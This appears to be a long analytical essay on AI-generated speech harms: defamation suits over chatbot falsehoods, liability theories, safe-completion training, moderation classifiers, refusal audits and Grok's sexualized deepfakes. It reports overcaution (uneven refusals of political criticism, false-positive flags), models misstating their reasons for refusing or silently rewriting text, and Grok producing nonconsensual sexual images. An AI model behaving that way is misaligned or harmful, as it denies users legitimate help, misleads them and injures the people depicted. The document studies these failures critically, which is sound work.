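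Cason distinguished knowing that a system makes mistakes from knowing that a particular statement is false. A newspaper editor also knows that some errors will get into print, but an editor can check a story before publishing it, while OpenAI's employees cannot read each answer in advance. By Cason's reasoning, a public figure can rarely prove actual malice the first time a model generates a false accusation.

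Calvert welcomes the ruling because it gives companies a reason to reduce false outputs. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, is less sure that the test will work well. OpenAI's expert had called the company's efforts industry-leading, and Walters presented nothing in reply. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard, so OpenAI will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not. He also thinks Walters's claim was too weak for anyone to learn much from the ruling about stronger claims.

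### Starbuck and the chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has a stronger argument about what the company knew. He sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October, including invented sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions. He says he wrote to Google about false statements on 31 July and 12 August, and that its legal department received both letters. He had also complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Starbuck uses Bard's statements as evidence that Google had been warned, though Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents them as the subject of the lawsuit.

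On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams (2026) explains that a plaintiff can support a claim of actual malice with circumstantial evidence, including an invented story, a claim so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, a motive to harm the plaintiff, and a refusal to admit a known error. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

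With a chatbot, it is unclear whose intent matters. Google objected that Starbuck's letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams would not rule out the legal department at that stage, partly because managing such tools is a team effort.

Starbuck cites output from Google's chatbot as evidence. He says it included an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and a report that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google asked the judge to disregard the alleged admission as the result of manipulative prompts. She declined because she could not rule out that the system can examine its own programming and had described it accurately. The parties can use discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, to investigate what produced the answer.

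The supposed confession would be weak evidence by itself. A model may be able to repeat instructions in its conversation, but training doesn't normally give it a record of what its engineers or executives wanted. A user can also draw an admission out of it with leading questions. Starbuck's own complaint is that these tools invent accusations and sources. Google's internal messages, training instructions and complaint records would be much better evidence of intent.

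The ruling decides less than its language about the chatbot suggests. To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, a claim only needs to be possible, and the judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour. Adams did not find that Google had biased its AI, or that any Google employee knew the statements were false. She had not seen the letters, and if they turn out to concern different accusations, they will be weaker evidence of what Google knew.

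The judge also left open whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it could. She didn't decide what effect Google's warnings to users had, because the warnings were not in the record. *Walters* had reached a later stage, after both sides had gathered evidence, so the two rulings do not contradict each other.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports a similar dispute in Illinois. James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews kept making false claims about him long after he told the company they were wrong. In September 2026 a judge let part of the case proceed, but Keene's allegations remain unproven. In both lawsuits, the plaintiff's complaints to the company may have given it the specific knowledge that was missing in *Walters*.

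### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin, who wrote before either ruling, propose an approach that would give plaintiffs much less need to prove intent. They compare an AI program to an employee or other agent who creates risks for other people, except that the program has no intentions. They argue that the people and companies that use the program should be responsible for those risks.

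The law already has two methods for dealing with absent or unknowable intentions. A court can ascribe an intention to someone, as it does when they act knowing that injury is almost certain to follow. It can also apply an objective standard, which compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, regardless of what the defendant was thinking.

Under their proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly or knowingly, the companies behind an AI program would be liable for failing to act reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a financial adviser with a duty to put clients first, a company could not lower the standard by giving the work to a model.

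A court would then treat a chatbot's false accusation more like a defect in a product's design than like a carelessly reported article. It would weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. It could examine how the company chose its training data, whether the company filtered and tested outputs, and whether it updated the system as problems appeared. A warning label would not excuse a poor design. If one company trained the model, a second adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would have duties that matched its role.

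The change might not have helped Walters, who offered no evidence of what reasonable care required and had suffered no damage. It could help Starbuck more, because a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have done more after receiving his letters, and he would not need the confession the chatbot generated. The design claims in *Garcia* use similar reasoning, while the Munich ruling went further and held Google responsible without proof of fault.

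Ayres and Balkin justify the lower standard by the purpose of mental-state tests, which is to protect human liberty and keep people from silencing themselves out of fear. A program has no political liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits.

But a company facing negligence claims over what its model says about public figures could train the model to avoid accusations against politicians, including true ones. Ayres and Balkin anticipate part of this objection. They accept that readers have a right to receive information, but note that a reader's interest in hearing a malicious lie doesn't protect the person who publishes it. That is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the actual-malice rule also benefits readers by encouraging publishers to print true stories they cannot prove beyond doubt. The Supreme Court derived that rule from the First Amendment, so lower courts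 could not replace it for public figures without first deciding that it doesn't apply to model outputs.

Negligence also has a weakness, because it generally covers only harms that a reasonable person could foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, predicts that developers will call a harm unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. The article rejects that argument as a way to deflect responsibility. Its position is persuasive for false accusations, since developers themselves warn that their models make things up, but it is harder to defend for a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

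The proposal also needs a person or company to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that AI agents can now publish and make transactions without a human approving the action at the time, sometimes with no identifiable human responsible. Google is easy to find, but an anonymous person running a freely downloadable model may not be. Rajagopalan doesn't think making the agent a legal person would solve this. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have worked because the people who acted for them could be questioned, prosecuted and replaced.

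Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to call an AI system's conduct intentional. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate this question from whether the system is a legal person, so a developer or user can still be responsible.

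Gervais and Nay's approach differs from Ayres and Balkin's mainly in the evidence a court would examine. Ayres and Balkin would presume intent from foreseeable consequences, while Gervais and Nay would also consider how the agent behaved. An agent that kept finding new ways to contact someone after being blocked might therefore count as harassing them, even if its developer never wanted that. A single mistaken sentence from a chatbot would provide little such behaviour to examine.

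### Judging the likely effect

Courts mostly assess fault after someone has complained of harm, but a developer can consider what a text would help a reader do before its model answers. OpenAI centred its safety training for GPT-5 on this question in August 2025, with a method called "safe completion".

Its previous policy on illegal activity told models to refuse requests that sought instructions for wrongdoing or too closely resembled them. The newer policy depends on whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For instance, a model can describe the common methods of car thieves in broad terms but should not provide a practical guide to stealing a car.

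Yuan and colleagues describe two stages of training. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance when details would be risky, and refuses when it cannot safely help at all, with a short reason and an alternative. In the second stage it produces its own answers and receives a reward for each. One score, *s*, measures compliance with the safety policy from 0 to 1. Another, *h*, measures helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is their product:

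*r = h × s*

Suppose a detailed guide to a crime scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a useful general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Rewards like these, though only illustrative, train the model to look for the most helpful answer that the policy allows. When GPT-5 received the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, it declined to give the calculations. It recommended safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

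OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less serious.

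Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. For the smaller models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, and 87% of those from the model trained to refuse. They also found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, OpenAI found that about 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

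These results are good evidence that a model can help more without becoming less safe by OpenAI's measures. They don't measure whether anyone used an answer to hurt someone. Another model did most of the grading, and any grader can only predict a text's likely effect. A general explanation that would be harmless to a beginner may give an expert the missing step.

OpenAI still considers intent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, its policy is to refuse even general information that it would otherwise allow. Researchers have also continued to combine the two approaches. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift towards judging outputs and offering constructive alternatives, but its own method still separates requests a model should answer from those it should refuse, and changes what the refusal contains.

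### Choosing one answer for many senders

The effect of an answer depends on who receives it, and a model usually lacks that information. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine the same message coming from 1,000 different users. If they all ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find, so Claude can explain what not to combine and why. A request for step-by-step instructions to make dangerous gases calls for more caution because its wording points more clearly to harm.

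Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about which requests to help with as "more like policies than individual choices". Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use its help to hurt others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most users requesting them have bad motives, because the possible harm is small or the remaining users would benefit greatly.

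The reasoning can be put into a simple calculation. Suppose 10,000 people send the same question and five of them mean harm, so the probability that any one sender means harm is *p* = 0.0005. Let *B* be the benefit of an answer to an honest sender and *H* the damage if a malicious sender succeeds. The answer increases a malicious sender's chance of success by *u*. Leaving other considerations aside, the model should answer if:

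*(1 − p)B > p × u × H*

Here *B* is 1 and *H* is 10,000, so one successful attack does as much harm as 10,000 useful answers do good. The last row of the table raises the number of malicious senders from 5 to 50.

| Situation | *p* | *u* | Expected benefit per request | Expected harm per request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer adds little to what a search would find | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.9995 | 0.25 | Answer |
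| The answer supplies details that are hard to find | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 2.5 | Withhold or answer in part |
| The answer adds little, but more senders mean harm | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.995 | 2.5 | Withhold or answer in part |

With five malicious senders, the decision changes when *u* reaches about 0.2, but a partial answer can still be worthwhile above that point. If leaving out the practical details reduced the benefit to 0.6 and *u* to 0.02, the expected benefit would be about 0.6 and the expected harm 0.1. That is better than refusing, which yields neither, and much better than the full answer in the second row. Safe completion is meant to produce answers of this kind.

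The table's last row shows that the user's purpose still matters. A threatening phrase raises the estimate of *p*, and a tenfold increase reverses the decision even though the answer hasn't changed. Although developers can count how often people send a question, they cannot count the motives behind it. Estimates of *H* are also uncertain, especially for rare disasters. Anthropic excludes a few cases from this weighing, including serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

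Answering still allows some harm. In the first row, five malicious senders each gain a 5% greater chance of success, which amounts to one additional successful attack for every 40,000 requests. The victim of that attack might reasonably object that small benefits to thousands of strangers do not make up for it. But refusing also harms people, possibly including a parent trying to keep a child away from dangerous chemicals.

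When the model withholds the answer in the second row, 9,995 honest people go without it because of five others. A platform that removes a threatening post is responding to something its author did, but these honest askers did nothing wrong. Anthropic accepts that Claude may have to decline a sufficiently dangerous request "even if this particular person is being honest".

People accept similar restrictions elsewhere. US pharmacies limit how much of certain cold medicines anyone can buy, because a few customers would use them to make methamphetamine. But a legislature set that limit, customers can find out about it in advance, and it applies to everyone. A model's refusal may depend on an undisclosed estimate of risk, and another user might get the answer by wording the question differently.

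Anthropic wants Claude to decline such requests without judgment and to acknowledge that the user is probably not malicious. This makes the refusal less insulting, but a toxicologist who needs the details still doesn't get them. Partial answers help people who need only general information, but they help experts much less.

Mistaken refusals may also affect some groups more than others. If a model associates a dialect, a religion or a country with danger, honest members of that group will be refused more often for the same question. Developers can test for this by changing only those details in a request and comparing the answers.

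## Stopping content before it is generated

When a model declines a request, it doesn't produce the text the user wanted, whereas a platform can rarely stop a person from writing a post. Developers can therefore prevent some harms that platforms can only limit. Developers' mistakes are also harder to find, because a wrongly declined request leaves no answer to review.

### Checks at upload

Platforms can still stop some posts before other users see them. The most precise method is hash matching, in which a program converts an image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. It finds copies of child abuse images even if someone has resized or slightly altered them.

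Hash matching works well against a photograph that circulates for years, but it finds only images already on the list, so it misses newly generated ones. Once a reviewer adds an image, the platform can block further copies, but a model can produce a different image from the same request in seconds.

Upload filters can cover more material. YouTube's Content ID compares new videos with files supplied by copyright owners, while other filters use classifiers to judge material that nobody has reviewed. Classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching, and those mistakes become a legal problem when the law requires platforms to use classifiers. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads, but it warned that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

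Platforms are under growing pressure to act early. In September, the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned them that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people).

### Five places where a developer can intervene

A developer can act on the training data, in post-training, through operator instructions, and by checking the request or the answer.

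| Step | What it can stop | Precision | Who can see it | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Knowledge of a whole subject | Low, since honest users lose the knowledge too | Almost nobody outside the developer | Hard, though a user can supply the missing facts |
| Post-training | Certain kinds of answer | Moderate, since the model can consider context but may misjudge it | Users see refusals but not the training behind them | Moderate for the developer, and for anyone who has downloaded the model |
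| Operator instructions | Topics in one product | Varies with the wording | The operator, and often not the user | Easy |
| Check on the request | Suspicious requests, before the model replies | Limited, since no answer exists yet | Users may see a block but not the reason | Easy for the company |
| Check on the answer | Harmful passages in a reply | Usually better, since there is a text to judge | Users may see a block but not the text | Easy for the company |

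Filtering the training data is the most drastic step, because a model cannot easily provide what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of several models. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the subject. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a conversation, for instance through a search tool.

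Filtering training data suits narrow technical subjects. It would not have kept ChatGPT from accusing Mark Walters of embezzlement, because the accusation did not come from any page in the training data. It would also work badly for hate speech, since a model trained without slurs would be poor at recognizing them.

Post-training can teach a model to make finer distinctions within a subject. The developer does most of this work before release, and the result carries over to every product that uses the model. Operator instructions are much easier to change, since an operator can rewrite them in minutes. This helps in an emergency, but a few careless sentences can also undo earlier work, as they did before Grok's "MechaHitler" posts.

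Checks on requests and answers are usually programs separate from the model, so a developer can add or remove them without retraining it. Checking the request can save the computation needed to write an answer, but the program has to predict what the answer would contain. Checking the answer removes the need for prediction, but the product must either hold the text back until the check is complete or risk cutting it off partway through.

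Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) report in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that ChatGPT appears to run both the request and the answer through OpenAI's moderation tool. They gave that tool 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues, which should break few rules, and it flagged 2.4% of them. Of the flags, 81.5% were for violence. The tool flagged an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and information about human rights violations in Turkmenistan. Both look like false positives, because OpenAI's description of the tool distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral depictions.

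Anthropic has published lower figures for classifiers with a narrower purpose, mainly to prevent help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that checking requests and answers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. It refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computing of the researchers' baseline, a single classifier.

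Those rates probably would not apply to hate speech, because news reports and satire often use the same words as abuse. Determined users sometimes get past each of the five steps, which is a reason to combine several, but each added step can cause more false refusals.

### The comparison with prior restraint

Lawyers call a ban that takes effect before publication a prior restraint, and US courts are especially suspicious of such bans. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper, but accepted that the state could punish libel after publication. In 1971 the Court refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

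The legal scholar Thomas Emerson explained why prior restraint is viewed with suspicion in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955). A censor who must approve everything examines far more speech than a prosecutor who chooses cases. Forbidding a text is also easier than punishing its author, which requires a trial. And because censors mostly work out of view, the public has little chance to criticize their decisions.

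A model's safety systems have similar features. Classifiers can check every exchange, and a block costs the company almost nothing. Suppressed content also leaves nothing to inspect. The author of a removed post usually has a copy and can show it to a journalist or a judge, who can compare it with the rule. A user whose request is refused has only the request and can only guess whether the answer would have broken any rule.

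Emerson also worried about delay, since a licensing board could hold up a pamphlet until it no longer mattered. That concern doesn't apply well to chatbots, because a user whose request is refused finds out within seconds and can try something else.

A more important difference is who imposes the restriction. A state that bans a pamphlet forbids everyone to publish it and can punish those who do. A developer whose model declines to write a pamphlet is more like a ghostwriter turning down a commission, since the user is still free to write it. A law that forced the ghostwriter to accept would itself raise a free speech problem.

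Users' freedom to create content themselves helps them less when they lack the skill. Most people can write a rude limerick without help, but few can produce a realistic illustration. Switching to another app may not help either if many products use the same model.

The distinction between state and company also weakens when a government is behind the refusal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the Supreme Court treated its campaign as an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. Government pressure on a US developer to suppress lawful answers could face the same objection. China openly imposes such requirements, and Dai and colleagues quote its rule that generated content must reflect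 "core socialist values".

The analogy therefore fails as a legal argument against a company acting on its own judgment. Its point about inspection is still a good one, and examining a single refusal can't resolve it. But outsiders can send a model thousands of similar requests and look for a pattern in which ones it refuses.

### Refusals to criticize governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Meta created and finances the Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. In March 2026 the Board sent the same political requests to 10 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, changing only the place and the target.

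Five of the 10 jurisdictions enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the Board chose four targets: a public office, a named leader, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

The Board made seven requests about each target. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence against the target or write a limerick about it. The Board repeated every request five times, which would have produced 14,000 responses, but technical failures reduced the total to 13,524.

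Reviewers labelled a sample of responses by hand and used the labels to build classifiers that identified refusals in the rest. The classifiers agreed with human judgments 97% of the time on a separate sample. An answer that dodged the task, such as a limerick that praised its target, counted as a refusal.

| Request | Refusals for permissive jurisdictions | Refusals for restrictive jurisdictions |
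|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material justifying or satirizing violence | 94% | 92% |

The gap in refusals of critical material was too large to attribute to chance. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

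Some models accounted for most of the difference between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 59% for restrictive ones. The corresponding rates were 1% and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, 0% and 30% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and 23% and 24% for GPT-5.2. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The Board's separate table on Taiwan gives some rates inconsistent with these, including refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, so the figures for individual models deserve less weight than the averages.

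Taiwan complicates the Board's interpretation because it protects political speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the 10 jurisdictions. The models may have been responding to how contentious a place is as well as to its laws.

The models often gave reasons, but a user who believed them would come away with a false idea of the rules. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, and once said it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that such statements are at most clues to a model's training.

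When models did give opinions, they were more likely to say users should support a permissive government than a restrictive one. But they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. Concern for the user may explain part of this. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 that advised against it in permissive ones.

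The same concern could explain why the models refused some of the flyers. The Board's prompt placed the protest in the country whose government the flyer would criticize, and distributing such a flyer in Thailand could lead to prison. The Board argues that the models extend repressive laws into free countries, and gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticize China or Saudi Arabia. Its flyer prompt did not test that case. The limerick requests come closer to testing it because they mentioned no protest, and the models refused them less often.

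The Board tested the models only in English, through programming interfaces instead of consumer apps. It also switched off the extra safety filters that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services provide. The refusals therefore came from the models themselves, and an operator's instructions or a classifier could change the refusal rates in a real product. The Board could not determine what caused the pattern of refusals, because biased training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions could produce it alone or together.

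A hidden rule and an accidental tendency need different corrections, but the user doesn't get the flyer in either case. The Board wants developers to look for such effects at every stage of development and to disclose government requests that influence their models' output.

### Refusals that change without notice

The Board's results cover one month, and a developer can change a model's behaviour at any time. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to track such changes. In the summer of 2025, they used it every two weeks to prompt GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the Wikipedia articles. They gave DeepSeek the articles in English and Chinese.

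GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the articles on average and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but it refused about 31% of articles on topics that are politically sensitive in China.

The difference between the two OpenAI models may have little to do with social issues. In 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, the stated reason was that the text was too long. Without those, its refusal rate would be roughly 1.2%, about the same as GPT-5's. But the stated reason is doubtful in some cases. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its length, though it repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

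The most striking changes concerned Israel and abortion. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20% as Texas legislators were passing a bill that allowed private lawsuits over abortion pills. OpenAI had not announced a policy change on either subject. The timing suggests political pressure but doesn't prove it, and Dai and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

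The samples were also small, with about ten articles per topic, so the rise on Israel may amount to four articles, and the rise on abortion came from two. To check whether the abortion results were a fluke, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 some of the articles another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", the control. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that article in the regular rounds. Refusals of abortion articles were therefore common in September, but it is hard to say how much they had increased without similar repeats from August.

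AI Watchman counts only open refusals. In one exchange, DeepSeek was asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan and instead produced text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A user who had not seen the original would not know that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also call GPT-5's summaries and partial answers deceptive, which is too harsh when the response includes a notice that something has been left out. Still, as developers replace refusals with safe completions, counting refusals will measure less of what models withhold.

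Each round of monitoring cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and that repeating each request enough times to measure random variation could multiply that cost by a hundred. A developer could run the same tests on its own models far more easily.

### Grok's sexualized images on X

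The opposite failure, producing content a model should have refused, is much easier to see when the results are public. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that, according to a lawsuit by Virginia, Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users in December 2025. People on X could then post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The same group of companies ran both the model and the platform, so it could have intervened at every stage, from training the model to removing posts.

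The research group AI Forensics examined images from about 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Particle.news' *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X’s Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated there were roughly three million sexualized images in 11 days.

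*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group when it reports "at least" 23,000 images of children. That figure is an estimate and the true number could be lower, but even a fraction of it would be a serious failure.

X's first step, on 9 January, was to limit Grok's image features on the platform to paying subscribers, but Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* notes that similar functions remained available elsewhere, including on the separate Grok website. A subscription fee also doesn't distinguish harmless edits from abusive ones.

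Within days the company announced a restriction on the content itself. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* reports that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, whether or not the user paid. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise to stop "undressing" images in jurisdictions where they are illegal.

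The changes did not fully solve the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualized images after users said the people shown had not consented, but it does not date the tests. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still online. A new restriction on generation does not remove existing images, so a company in this position also has to find and remove them, as a platform does.

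Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXSI, blames "bad actors" and says it promptly tightened its protections. In July it sued a user for the first time, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that the company was also defending itself against lawsuits that held it responsible. The user and the company can both be responsible, since a user's crime doesn't explain why the tool carried out the request.

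Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but UK law treats the platform and the model differently. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with one another on X. The Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic, in which case the service needs age checks. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. Creating or requesting intimate images without consent became a criminal offence on 6 February, but the offence applies to the people who make or request them.

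According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content, which include preventing people from encountering it and removing it quickly. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding against X by then.

The EU investigation, which began on 26 January, was also undecided in early December. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* lists two preventive duties at issue. X had to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and send the Commission a separate risk assessment of Grok's features. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A duty to assess risks in advance will achieve little if platforms can leave an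 integrated model out of their reports.

Canada's privacy commissioner found that the Grok deepfakes broke Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, June 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

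The EU now legally requires prevention in AI systems themselves. A ban on "nudification" tools has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the agreed ban as covering systems designed to make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems that companies put on the market without "reasonable safety measures" against such use. A general image model can therefore be lawful even if it occasionally fails, but regulators will have to decide how many failures are compatible with reasonable measures.

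Here the state requires content to be blocked before it exists, so the comparison with prior restraint fits better than it did for a company's own refusals. The ban is easier to defend than a rule against political flyers, because the images violate the rights of identifiable people and removing them later cannot fully undo the harm. A vague standard could still lead developers to block lawful nudity.

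Even strict enforcement against large developers would leave much of the problem untouched. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in or had links to deepfake pornography on the sites they examined. They write that most of the harm is on small, often offshore websites. They want the ban to apply to pages that direct visitors to nudification apps, and to the misuse of freely downloadable models, whose original developers can no longer check requests or answers.

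## How volume changes the work and its errors

A company that wants to block harmful content before it appears has to check every request, and only software can do that. Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when it runs billions of times a day. Platforms have the same problem, but their task is hard to compare with a chatbot's because the published figures measure different things.

### What the published figures count

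The DSA requires a platform that restricts content to send the user a "statement of reasons" explaining what it restricted and why. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects these statements. In early September 2026, it held about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, covering the previous 180 days. Software had made 43% of the decisions without human involvement.

Each statement records a decision to remove, demote, age-restrict or otherwise limit an item, as Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* explains. Many of these decisions have little to do with speech. Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database* reports that a few marketplaces dominate the total, and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. TikTok removed about 112 million items, including adverts and comments, under its EU reporting in the second half of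 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. That is about 3% of the database's six-month total, although the periods differ.

TikTok's own global figures give a better idea of moderation on a social network. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, and that automated systems made 97% of the removals. TikTok also reinstated 8,838,710 videos, equal to 4.8% of its removals. The reinstatement rate is a poor measure of TikTok's mistakes because many users never ask for a review.

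Chatbot companies publish more about use than about moderation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent 2.627 billion messages a day in late June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. The count covers consumer plans, not business or education plans, and one conversation can contain many messages.

The daily number of messages is almost certainly higher now. Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (November 2026) quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 700 million in July 2025, and generated 1.5 billion images a week. If each user sent as many messages as in July 2025, the total would be about 4.4 billion a day. It could be higher still, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first.

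| Figure | Approximate number per day | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of reasons in the DSA database, 2026 | 21 million | Content that platforms left alone, and decisions outside the EU |
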